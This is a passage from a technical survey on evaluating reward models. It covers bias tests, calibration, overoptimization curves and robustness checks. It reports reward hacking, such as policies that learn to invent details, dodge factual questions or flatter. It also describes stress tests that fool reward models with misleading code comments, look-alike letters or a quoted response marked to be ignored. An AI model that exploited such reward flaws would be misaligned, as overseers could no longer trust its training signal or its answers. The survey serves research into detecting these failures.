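The evidence that the penalty lowered accuracy is stronger than the evidence for why. Accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ has a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52, entirely below the unpenalised average. But confidence rose by only 0.04, and the team did not test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. A policy that has learned to write less might simply answer less carefully. There was also little to correct, since RLHF without the penalty lengthened responses only from 192 to 204 tokens, and Fein and colleagues had found that this reward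 model already penalises verbosity.

A separate experiment used best-of-64 sampling to test a published correction that fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. The correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04 for the five reward models. But among responses to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and for three of the models the correlation changed from positive to negative. When Ai2's reward model picked the best of 64 mathematics solutions, the correction lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

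Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence that it removed one bias without creating another. Twelve reported better results from a policy but did not check what happened to other features.

### Why a length figure alone is not enough

A reward model with a small length effect can still have large biases of other kinds. Skywork's Llama-based model has the smallest length gap of the five, 7.5 points, but it also has the second-largest hedging penalty and a 24-point effect of answer order in mathematics. A card that reported only length would make this model look like the least biased of the five.

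If the developer has corrected for length, the figure is even less informative, because the correction was designed to bring it close to zero and a low value on similar data is almost guaranteed. It is more useful to know how the correction affected other features, especially those that tend to vary with length. Confidence is one, because hedging takes words, and agreement may be another. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts describing a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although the training experiment found no clear sign of this.

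A developer should therefore rerun every bias test after any correction, then use the reward model to train, or select responses from, at least two policies from different families. The results can support a claim such as "length, confidence and agreement did not shift with these two policies", but not a claim that the reward model is unbiased, because the bias may have moved to a feature that nobody measured.

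### Automatic probes

Controlled tests take work to write and cover only the features that someone thought to check. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), an open-source library, can help with both problems. It works with most reward models on Hugging Face and includes ready-made probes for length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy and repetition. Each probe compares the scores of paired responses and reports Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation.

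The default probes use too few pairs for their results to be worth publishing. There are three pairs for length, one for repetition and two for each of the others. With two pairs, both differences will have the same sign half the time even if the reward model has no bias. Such small samples also produce extreme effect sizes. For sycophancy, the effect size d is −5.8 for Skywork's 2024 model and −11.9 for ArmoRM, while researchers usually consider 0.8 large. For repetition, d is infinite because a single pair has no variation to divide by. Nadaf describes the defaults as diagnostic and recommends 10 to 30 times as many pairs, with bootstrap intervals.

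The library also has tools for examining the reward model's internals, but their results need careful interpretation too. One tool estimates how much each component adds to the score, and another swaps a component's activity between two responses and measures how the score changes. The two tools' rankings of components did not consistently agree, and for Skywork's model the average correlation was −0.26. A third tool finds a direction for a concept and pushes the model along it. On Skywork's model, pushing towards "confidence" raised the score, and so did pushing towards "hedging". These are opposites, so the directions probably contain something else that both sets of examples share. A model card that cited either result as evidence of a bias would be misleading.

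Automatic search can find biases that nobody would think to test. Lamparth and colleagues describe another team's audit of Skywork's Llama-based V2 model, in which software rewrote responses to add one attribute at a time while keeping the length the same. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 candidate attributes that a strong language model disliked, including invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from an official and triple spaces between words. (Searches for complete nonsense that scores highly are a more extreme version of this.)

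*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates the correction. It estimates which attributes most affect a reward model's scores on a new dataset, then edits the model's final layer to reduce their influence. On a test built from human votes in which style conflicts with people's choices, five reward models picked the preferred response 33% of the time on average before editing and 51% after. This is a large improvement, which brings them up to chance on deliberately difficult pairs. The system chooses what to edit without knowing which responses people preferred, relying partly on how strongly scores vary with each attribute, so it could remove a useful signal if longer answers really are better in a dataset.

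### Reward models with readable weights

Another approach is to build the reward so that people can read what it favours. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. The reward is a weighted sum of a language model's grades on the items. The experiments used 89 of the items, mainly those on which the candidate responses varied. Three language models ranked responses according to the constitution, and the team fitted the starting weights to predict each model's rankings.

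The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. It was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Discovering this in a scalar reward model would have required a controlled test, but here the team could see it in a list of weights and change it. They penalised sycophancy, used the new reward to select responses, and fine-tuned each language model on the selection. Afterwards, the models' ratings of the same text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. The improvement extended to arguments, a type of text not in the training data.

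Sycophancy is hard to judge from one response, since a model may agree with a user who is right. As part of the reward, the grader therefore compares the response with new ones to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed.

The choice of rubric items can also keep some biases out of the trained policy. In one experiment, researchers changed preference labels on job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed much of this bias on to the policy, while rubric rewards passed on very little. The rubric item for discrimination measures whether a model treats people differently, but not which group benefits, so the reward had no direct way to learn the stereotype.

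A readable weight depends on which other items are in the rubric, so a positive weight on sycophancy could partly reflect a related quality, such as warmth, that the rubric measures poorly. Even with a heavy penalty on sycophancy, a reward model can favour the more flattering response if the grader misjudges how flattering it is. The weights also don't show behaviours missing from the rubric, and training could push a model towards them. Gaebler and colleagues selected responses from fixed sets and did not run reinforcement learning, which would exploit such gaps more.

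A developer of a scalar reward model could still use the idea by fitting rubric weights to the model's scores, then publishing the weights with the share of variation in the scores that they explain. If the share is low, readers will know that the weights leave out much of what the model rewards.

### How large a bias test should be

The number of questions determines how small a bias the test can detect. Let $a$ be the share of questions that the reward model gets right only with the plain answer, and $b$ the share it gets right only with the altered one. The gap is $b - a$, and with $n$ questions its 95% interval is approximately

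$$(b - a) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a + b - (b-a)^2}{n}}$$

If $a$ is 15% and $b$ is 5%, the gap is −10 points, and the interval depends on $n$ as follows:

| Questions | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±16 |
| 100 | ±8.5 |
| 500 | ±3.8 |
| 2,000 | ±1.9 |

A test with 30 questions could miss a bias of 10 points. About 500 questions per feature and subject is a reasonable minimum, and a developer who claims that one reward model is slightly less biased than another needs about 2,000. Developers should report each subject separately, since a bias can be large in mathematics and absent elsewhere. Five features and four subjects give 20 confidence intervals at the 95% level, and on average one of them will exclude zero by chance even if the model has no bias.

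Accuracy alone can miss an effect that matters in training. If hedging lowers a correct answer's score by 0.5, that answer may still outscore the wrong ones in every comparison, but under the RLHF formula with $\beta = 0.1$ the plain version becomes about 150 times more likely relative to the hedged one. The developer should also report the average change in score, divided by the typical spread of scores among one policy's responses to the same prompt.

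People should also check a sample of the altered answers. If 5% of the longer versions contain a new mistake, a reward model that penalizes those mistakes will appear to have a length bias of up to 5 points.

A set of tests that a developer could run and report might look like this:

| Test | Material | Results to report, with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 500 correct answers per subject, short and long, each against a wrong answer | Change in accuracy and in score |
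| Hedging | The same answers, with and without an expression of doubt | Change in accuracy and in score, split by whether the model ranks the plain answers correctly |
| Agreement | 500 questions per subject that the model gets right without a hint | How often it sides with a wrong suggestion and with a right one |
| Answer order | 500 questions per subject, with the correct option in each position | Accuracy for each position |
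| Selection | Best of 64 responses to 500 prompts, from two policies of different families | Change in length, stated confidence, agreement and accuracy compared with a random response |

The selection test needs 64,000 scores, far more than the others, but it requires no human labels if the prompts include questions with known answers.

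## Can its scores be read as probabilities?

The sample scores on Skywork's V2 model card imply that a judge would prefer the wrong answer to an arithmetic problem about once in 270 million comparisons. Whether a team can rely on such a figure depends on the reward model's calibration, a word that people use for three different properties:

- **Preference probability:** when the scores imply that a response has an 80% chance of winning, it wins about 80% of such comparisons.
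- **Comparability across prompts:** a score of 5 means the same quality for a poem as for a computer program.
- **Awareness of unfamiliar text:** the model reports a wider margin of error for text unlike its training data.

If a reward model gives two Arabic answers equal scores, Arabic speakers may be evenly split between them, or the model may have learned nothing about Arabic. The implied probability is 50% in both cases, and only a separate estimate of uncertainty would distinguish them.

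| Use | Preference probability | Comparability across prompts | Awareness of unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, fixed N | Not needed | Not needed | Useful when N is large |
| Keeping the top share of a mixed collection | Not needed | Needed | Useful |
| Accepting responses above a fixed score | Needed, for single responses | Needed | Needed |
| RLHF | Affects the strength of the KL penalty | Not needed | Needed as the policy changes |

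RLHF does not need scores to be comparable across prompts, because adding the same constant to every score for one prompt does not change the optimal policy (*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, 2025).

The scale of the scores matters. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, used raw scores from one of Skywork's V2 models, minus a penalty proportional to length. How much better a response must be to justify 100 extra tokens therefore depends on the size of a typical score difference.

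### Measuring the error

For each comparison $i$ of $n$ with known winners, let $p_i$ be the implied probability that the response the reward model scores higher wins, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups the comparisons into bins by $p_i$ and averages the gap between the mean $p_i$ and the actual win rate in each bin, weighted by bin size $n_b$. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between $p_i$ and $y_i$.

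$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\big|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Preference datasets usually list the winner first, so a tester who computed the probability of the first response winning would find that it always wins. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for studying uncertainty in reward models, avoids this by counting each pair in both orders, which gives the same ECE as using only the probability that the model's preferred response wins.

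Here are invented results for 300 comparisons, with 100 in each bin:

| Score difference | Implied probability | Favourite wins | Gap (points) | Probability after dividing scores by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 58% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 22 | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% | 12 | 88% |

This reward model is right 73% of the time, which would be a good result on human votes, but its ECE is 0.16. Temperature scaling, here dividing every score by 3, reduces the ECE to almost zero and the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.18. The rankings don't change, so accuracy stays at 73%. The constant on EvalForge's model card comes from a fit of this kind. Because the correction also changes the effective KL penalty in RLHF, a developer should say whether the published scores already include it.

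ECE can be misleading by itself. A model that gave the higher-scoring response a 73% chance in every comparison would have an ECE of zero, although its probabilities wouldn't distinguish easy comparisons from hard ones. Its Brier score would be 0.20, which is worse than the corrected model's. Small samples also inflate ECE. With 100 comparisons per bin, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 in this example by chance alone.

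### How well calibrated are current models?

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, evaluated the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They converted the four scores for each item into probabilities that each response is the best one. The extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to several options is

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

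The formula printed in their appendix omits the exponentials, so anyone repeating the measurement should check the code. They left out the Ties domain.

Better-calibrated models tended to have higher leaderboard scores. The correlation was strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest for Math and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in Math and precise instruction following because one small slip can make a response completely wrong.

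Some of this correlation is automatic. If a reward model puts nearly all the probability on one response in every item, its ECE on this test is half its error rate, so a more accurate model will look better calibrated even if it is just as overconfident. ECE therefore adds the most information beyond accuracy when two models have similar accuracy.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes the reward model itself so that it gives a probability for each rating from 1 to 9 instead of a single number. Its score is the average rating, weighted by those probabilities. Some training examples also carry a label of good, normal or bad, which steers the model towards ratings of 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3. On RewardBench, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 26.72% for the underlying 32B language model to 10.62% after preference training, and to 5.18% when training included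 the quality labels.

The 5.18% ECE is for placing single responses in the three quality tiers, not for predicting which of two responses people prefer, so it can't be compared with the leaderboard results. The last training step used the same kind of label as the test, and the comparison doesn't include a Bradley-Terry model. Test accuracy also rose from 70% to 91%, which would lower the ECE of any confident model. With the quality labels, the model's accuracy on RewardBench pairs fell from 91.3% to 88.9%, though its PPE results improved slightly.

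Process reward models can be much too optimistic. Teams often read their scores as the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this reading in *Know What You Don't Know* by having a language model finish each partial solution many times and counting the correct answers. They tested a leading process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with six language models. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500, a set of problems similar to its training data, and 0.24 to 0.51 on harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

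The result varies because a strong language model can correctly finish a solution that a weak one can't, and the reward model has no information about which one will continue. A calibration figure therefore applies only to a particular language model and set of problems. Temperature scaling and two similar corrections often failed on AIME because they give equal scores the same corrected value, whatever the problem. Training a new output layer on measured success rates worked better, and brought the ECE on AIME below 0.10 for all six language models.

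Park and colleagues show that calibration matters in best-of-N sampling when harder problems get more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a 99% chance of at least one success takes $\log(0.01)/\log(1-p)$ attempts, which is 2 for $p = 0.9$ and 44 for $p = 0.1$. With the raw scores as $p$, this rule gave each problem about one attempt, and Llama 3.2 1B solved 23% of MATH500. With calibrated scores, it solved 46%, close to the 48% it reached with a fixed 64 attempts, using about two-thirds of the compute.

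### Comparing scores across prompts

Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, so it gives no reason to expect the logistic function to turn a single score into the probability that the response is good. Someone who wants a fixed threshold might still use it this way. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tried this conversion in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, using Skywork's Llama-based V2 model on answers from PPE. The implied probability was 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. After a correction fitted to 100 labelled answers, the Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than the 0.249 from a constant guess of 47%.

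Filtering a mixed collection works better than the theory guarantees. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) kept the highest-scoring 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, an early NVIDIA dataset. Across six reward models, the selected responses had an average human helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a 0-to-4 scale, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

Subtracting from each score the reward model's average score for separately generated responses to the same prompt made the selected responses worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, even though it didn't change the ranking within each prompt. The per-prompt constants that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free evidently contained useful information about which prompts had good answers.

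Selecting responses perfectly by their human ratings would have given an average of 3.73. Nearly all of the shortfall, 0.36 to 0.48 points, came from choosing too many responses to some prompts and too few to others. Ranking errors within prompts, which are the errors that standard benchmarks measure, accounted for only 0.04 to 0.06 points. Each response had only one rating, so some of the shortfall is probably noise in the ratings.

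Training can make scores more comparable across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without a target for the average rating of each prompt's responses. A 1.7B model trained with the target selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than the same model trained without it. It also ranked slightly fewer pairs correctly within prompts (75.3% against 76.1%), so a team choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the one that is worse at filtering responses.

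*WildReward* (2026) proposes measuring comparability as the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable response scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, whichever prompts they answer. Its reward model learns from users' reactions in real conversations and uses one scale for all prompts. In the HelpSteer test, however, the responses it selected averaged 3.24, within the range of the six others.

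A more direct remedy would be to have annotators compare responses to different prompts. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that this assumes people judge responses to every prompt on a single scale of value. That seems reasonable when the prompts are two wordings of the same question, but less so when one asks for a poem and the other for a program.

### Estimating the model's own uncertainty

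*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate a reward's margin of error. Two train an ensemble, either several output layers or several lightweight modifications of the same language model, and base the margin on the spread of its scores. The third switches off random parts of one model and measures how much the score changes. The fourth uses a Bayesian calculation that gives a wider margin when the model's internal representation of a response points in a direction the training pairs rarely covered.

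The free constant can also distort an ensemble's uncertainty estimates. Two members could agree on every ranking but differ by 10 points in every score, and the spread would then suggest great uncertainty where there is none. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the training loss that keeps the scores centred on zero.

The team trained these models on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The main measure gave credit for correct rankings in which the two margins of error didn't overlap, and subtracted credit for incorrect ones. No method was consistently best, and the starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian method and the ensemble of output layers did clearly better starting from a Skywork V2 reward model than from an ordinary Qwen3 language model. The benefit of larger models tapered off, which the team attributes to overconfidence.

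Expected calibration error (ECE) was generally below 0.10, but the team had chosen the training settings using a limit on calibration error. The error in the margins was also small, but that measure only penalises margins that are too narrow, so a model with uselessly wide margins would score perfectly. RewardBench is also only a mild test of how a model handles unfamiliar text. A developer who wants to claim that a model's margins show where it is unreliable should test it on a language or subject missing from the training data and report whether the margins widen.

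Agnihotri and Kapoor's results suggest that even a carefully calibrated model can fail this kind of test. When their judge gave an answer a probability above 0.9 of being correct, the answer was right 87% of the time in mathematics but only 74% of the time in programming, where the judge had to read code without running it.

### When people disagree

A reward model's probabilities can match the split in users' preferences even when neither response is the right one, as when half of all users want a blunt answer and half want a gentle one. The model is calibrated in this sense if, among the pairs where it implies a 60% preference for one response, about 60% of people's votes go to that response. This check needs only one vote per pair, so PPE's human votes would suit it well.

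Developers can easily lose information about how many people prefer each response before training starts. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A. If the developer keeps only the majority vote of three annotators, A wins 65% of the time, and with five annotators it wins 68%. A model that fits those labels perfectly will overstate how many people prefer A. Dropping the pairs on which annotators differ most, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference, probably has a similar effect.

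The overall split can also hide a division between groups. If half the population prefers A 90% of the time and the other half 30%, the overall figure of 60% is wrong for both groups. A model that gives a probability for each possible rating could represent this division as two peaks, one high and one low. Thies and colleagues describe another approach, by Halpern and colleagues (2025), which trains several reward functions together so that their combined predictions match the split among annotators.

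Even if a reward model estimates the split in people's preferences perfectly, the policy trained on it may not reproduce that split. If 60% of people prefer A and the policy was equally likely to write A or B before training, the RLHF formula with $\beta = 1$ makes it write A 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, A becomes about 58 times as likely as B, so the policy writes the minority's preferred answer less than 2% of the time.

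### Does better calibration produce a better policy?

Nobody has shown this yet. Thies and colleagues leave the question to future work, and the *RewardUQ* team deliberately did no policy training.

Agnihotri and Kapoor come closest. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on mathematics problems with two judges built on the same 27B language model. One judge's probability comes from an output layer trained for decisions, and the other's comes from the language model's ordinary next-word probabilities. Both judges used the same prompt and the same 1,024 labelled answers for calibration. The table shows each judge's expected calibration error (ECE) on Qwen3's answers during training, and Qwen3's accuracy on MATH500 afterwards.

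| Reward | ECE during training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Next-word probabilities | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Trained output layer | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | 76.9% |

The better-calibrated judge led by 1.3 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1, and there was only one training run per reward. Employees of FuturixAI, which built the judge, wrote the paper, and they make no claim about which judge trains the better policy. Even a clear lead wouldn't have shown that better calibration was the cause, because the better-calibrated judge also ranked answers better. When only one of eight answers was correct, it put that answer first 59% of the time, against 52% for the other judge.

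In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only problems that the starting policy usually failed. The judge became overconfident on these problems, assigning an average probability of 0.28 when 17% of answers were correct. Training with the judge improved the policy by 1.9 points, while training on the answer key improved it by 3.1. They attribute the smaller gain to the judge's overconfidence, but this gap could also be due to chance, and they did not repeat the run with a recalibrated judge.

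A cleaner experiment would train policies on the same reward model before and after a correction that changes its probabilities but none of its rankings. Researchers would have to tune $\beta$ separately for each version, or they would mostly be comparing two strengths of the KL penalty.

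## Does the model hold up when something searches for high scores?

Three things can expose errors that an ordinary benchmark misses: rewording a response without changing its meaning, moving an ordinary policy towards high-scoring responses through best-of-N sampling or RLHF, and deliberately searching for bad responses that score well. A reward model may hold up under one of these and fail under another, so "robust" on a model card means little by itself.

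### Rewording that should change nothing

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga et al., 2025) alters RewardBench items in 28 ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged. Some changes follow a fixed template, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. A third group targets code, mathematics and safety prompts. The paper tests ten reward models from the top of the leaderboard in December 2024. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of those models before and after six of the changes.

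| Change | Skywork v0.2, 8B | LxzGordon URM, 8B | Skywork v0.2, 27B | Skywork Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 88 → 86 | 85 → 82 | 93 → 92 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 84 → 60 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Chosen response quoted before the prompt, with a note to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 | 79 → 64 | 95 → 81 |
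| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| Misleading comments in code | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

For the last change, the team wrote "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the incorrect one. These comments don't affect how either program runs, but all four models then preferred the incorrect program more often than the correct one. The format swap exposed a flaw in RewardBench, where every correct mathematics answer appears in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one follows an "Answer" heading. Skywork's 8B model lost over 20 points when the team swapped the formats, so part of its original score probably came from recognising the box.

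Some of these changes matter more than others for training. A policy is unlikely to start writing in look-alike Cyrillic letters, but it could easily learn to praise its own code. The paraphrase results are less certain than they look, because Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases and the team checked only a small number by hand. If a paraphrase fixes a clumsy sentence in the worse response, the original ranking may no longer be right.

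The changes also altered the models' ranking. Of the seven models that return a score, the one most accurate on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with an extra penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the annotators' rating, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training on paraphrases alone also helped against the other changes. In RewardBench's Chat Hard category, the average loss of accuracy fell from 16.6 points to 8.7. But accuracy on the original items also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%, so a developer who reported only the RewardBench score would make the new model look worse than the old one. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, a language model judge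 preferred the new model's picks in up to 59% of cases.

Other teams can reuse the test. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, reports reWordBench results for reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

### The origin of the overoptimization curve

Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive, because people have to rate new responses at every stage of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and used the gold model only to measure the results.

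Proxy scores kept rising, while gold scores rose, peaked and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the early improvement, and $b$ describes the damage from the proxy's errors. Their values differ between the two methods and between reward models.

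By the best-of-N formula given earlier, best-of-16 has a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give), so $d \approx 1.35$. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gold gain is $1.35 \times (1 - 0.25 \times 1.35) \approx 0.90$. Other values of N give:

| Responses per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
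| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, best-of-16 achieves 90% of the maximum gain, and raising N from 147 to 60,000 loses a third of that maximum. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

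The peak comes at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Halving $b$ from 0.5 to 0.25 (with $a = 1$) moves the best-of-N peak from 1 nat to 4, but the reinforcement learning peak from about 7 nats to about 400. A small error in estimating $b$ can therefore make a forecast of when to stop an RLHF run badly wrong.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to text outside the proxy's training data, where a higher proxy score no longer predicts a higher gold score. For instance, length might always indicate quality in the training data, but not in the much longer answers that a policy learns to write. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall, because if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would still raise the gold score, only more slowly.

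Several of their other findings affect how a developer should report such a curve:

- Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.
- A 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B one, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.
- A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence.
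- Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL cannot be used to compare the two methods.

The gold model is a simplification because it can't represent the gap between what annotators choose and what people want. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

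In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) derived from theory a curve with the same shape as the best-of-N formula. In their version, $a$ is $\sqrt 2$ times the covariance between human quality ratings and reward, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. A developer could estimate it from a few hundred rated responses before optimizing anything. But they checked the forecast only up to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, and by the usual formula even best-of-2 reaches 0.19. In a DPO experiment, the actual gain was about half the theoretical gain. The method can therefore forecast the start of the curve but not the decline.

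### The curve on current models

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao's experiment with small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families. The gold score was the average of the scores from two Skywork V2 reward models. Two Gemma 4 models, used as an independent check, agreed with the gold score on about 86% of pairs.

For the reinforcement learning runs, the team used two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, each with 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs. The table shows the share of the proxy gain that was not matched by a gain in the gold score, $1 - \Delta\text{gold}/\Delta\text{proxy}$, and the policies' behaviour on two sets of 300 questions. One set contains questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented law, and the other contains ordinary factual questions.

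| Policy | Reward model | Gain not confirmed | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (start) | – | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None (start) | – | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen and Llama reward models are equally accurate, but policies trained with the Qwen model learned to make things up, while those trained with the Llama model learned to avoid answering. Neither reward model could check facts. Wang and colleagues found that the Qwen model gave higher scores to confident details and the Llama model to a show of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up.

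The gold score levelled off and fell by at most 0.1 standard deviations, even though the policies ended 112 to 261 nats from where they started. In Gao's experiment, it had collapsed. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller decline to the KL penalty. A single run with a looser penalty showed a slightly larger decline, which fits Gao's view of the penalty as early stopping. But the gold score can stay flat while behaviour changes seriously, as when the Llama policy trained with the Llama reward model ended up answering almost no factual questions.

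Results for best-of-N sampling conflict. Wang and colleagues saw no decline up to N = 256, or about 4.5 nats. *APLOT* (2025) reports that several reward models stopped improving or got worse beyond 2 nats (only about N = 19) when choosing among responses from Qwen2.5 7B. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models and found that a plain Bradley-Terry model gave the highest proxy scores, but the responses it chose got the lowest gold scores. Both papers introduce a new reward model and use the older kind as a baseline, which is an incentive to choose tests on which the baseline does badly. *APLOT* also used prompts from outside the training distribution, while Wang and colleagues drew training and test prompts from the same dataset.

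No gold model is needed when answers can be checked. Frick and colleagues used PPE's 32 responses per prompt to plot how often a reward model's top choice among N responses is correct, for N from 1 to 32. On the programming problems, many reward models chose worse answers as N increased. They suggest reporting both the curve's highest point and its value at N = 32, because a gap between them is a sign of overoptimization.

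The amount of preference data limits how much optimization can help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show in a simplified model that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses, and $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. In experiments with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For 40,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the data stops supporting further gains at about 11 nats. Doubling the data adds only 0.7 nats and raises the maximum gain by about 3%.

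More data can still help a reward model that is well below this maximum. At best-of-64, Wang and colleagues found that the unconfirmed share of the gain fell from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 17% with 80,000. A limit of 11 nats would make little sense for Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, which went past 100, because Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a direct reweighting of responses, which both use KL much more efficiently than reinforcement learning does.

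A low KL figure doesn't guarantee that accuracy has held up either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy fell from 50% to 33% early in training, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. That drop was measured on only 84 questions, but over the whole run the model lost 43 points on a larger set of 320. Its answers grew longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon. If the log recorded KL per token, as training software often does, a logged value of 0.007 would amount to about 2 nats over a 300-token answer. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer gives its unit.

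### Deliberate searches for bad responses

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduce Adv-RM, which trains a language model to find responses that a reward model overrates. They tested it on three leading reward models, including two from NVIDIA, where most of the team worked. A search succeeds on a prompt if the reward model gives a higher score to the response that an independent judge rates as worse. For comparison, the team trained an ordinary policy for three times as long as was useful.

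| Reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Ordinary overtraining, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| NVIDIA 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| NVIDIA 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

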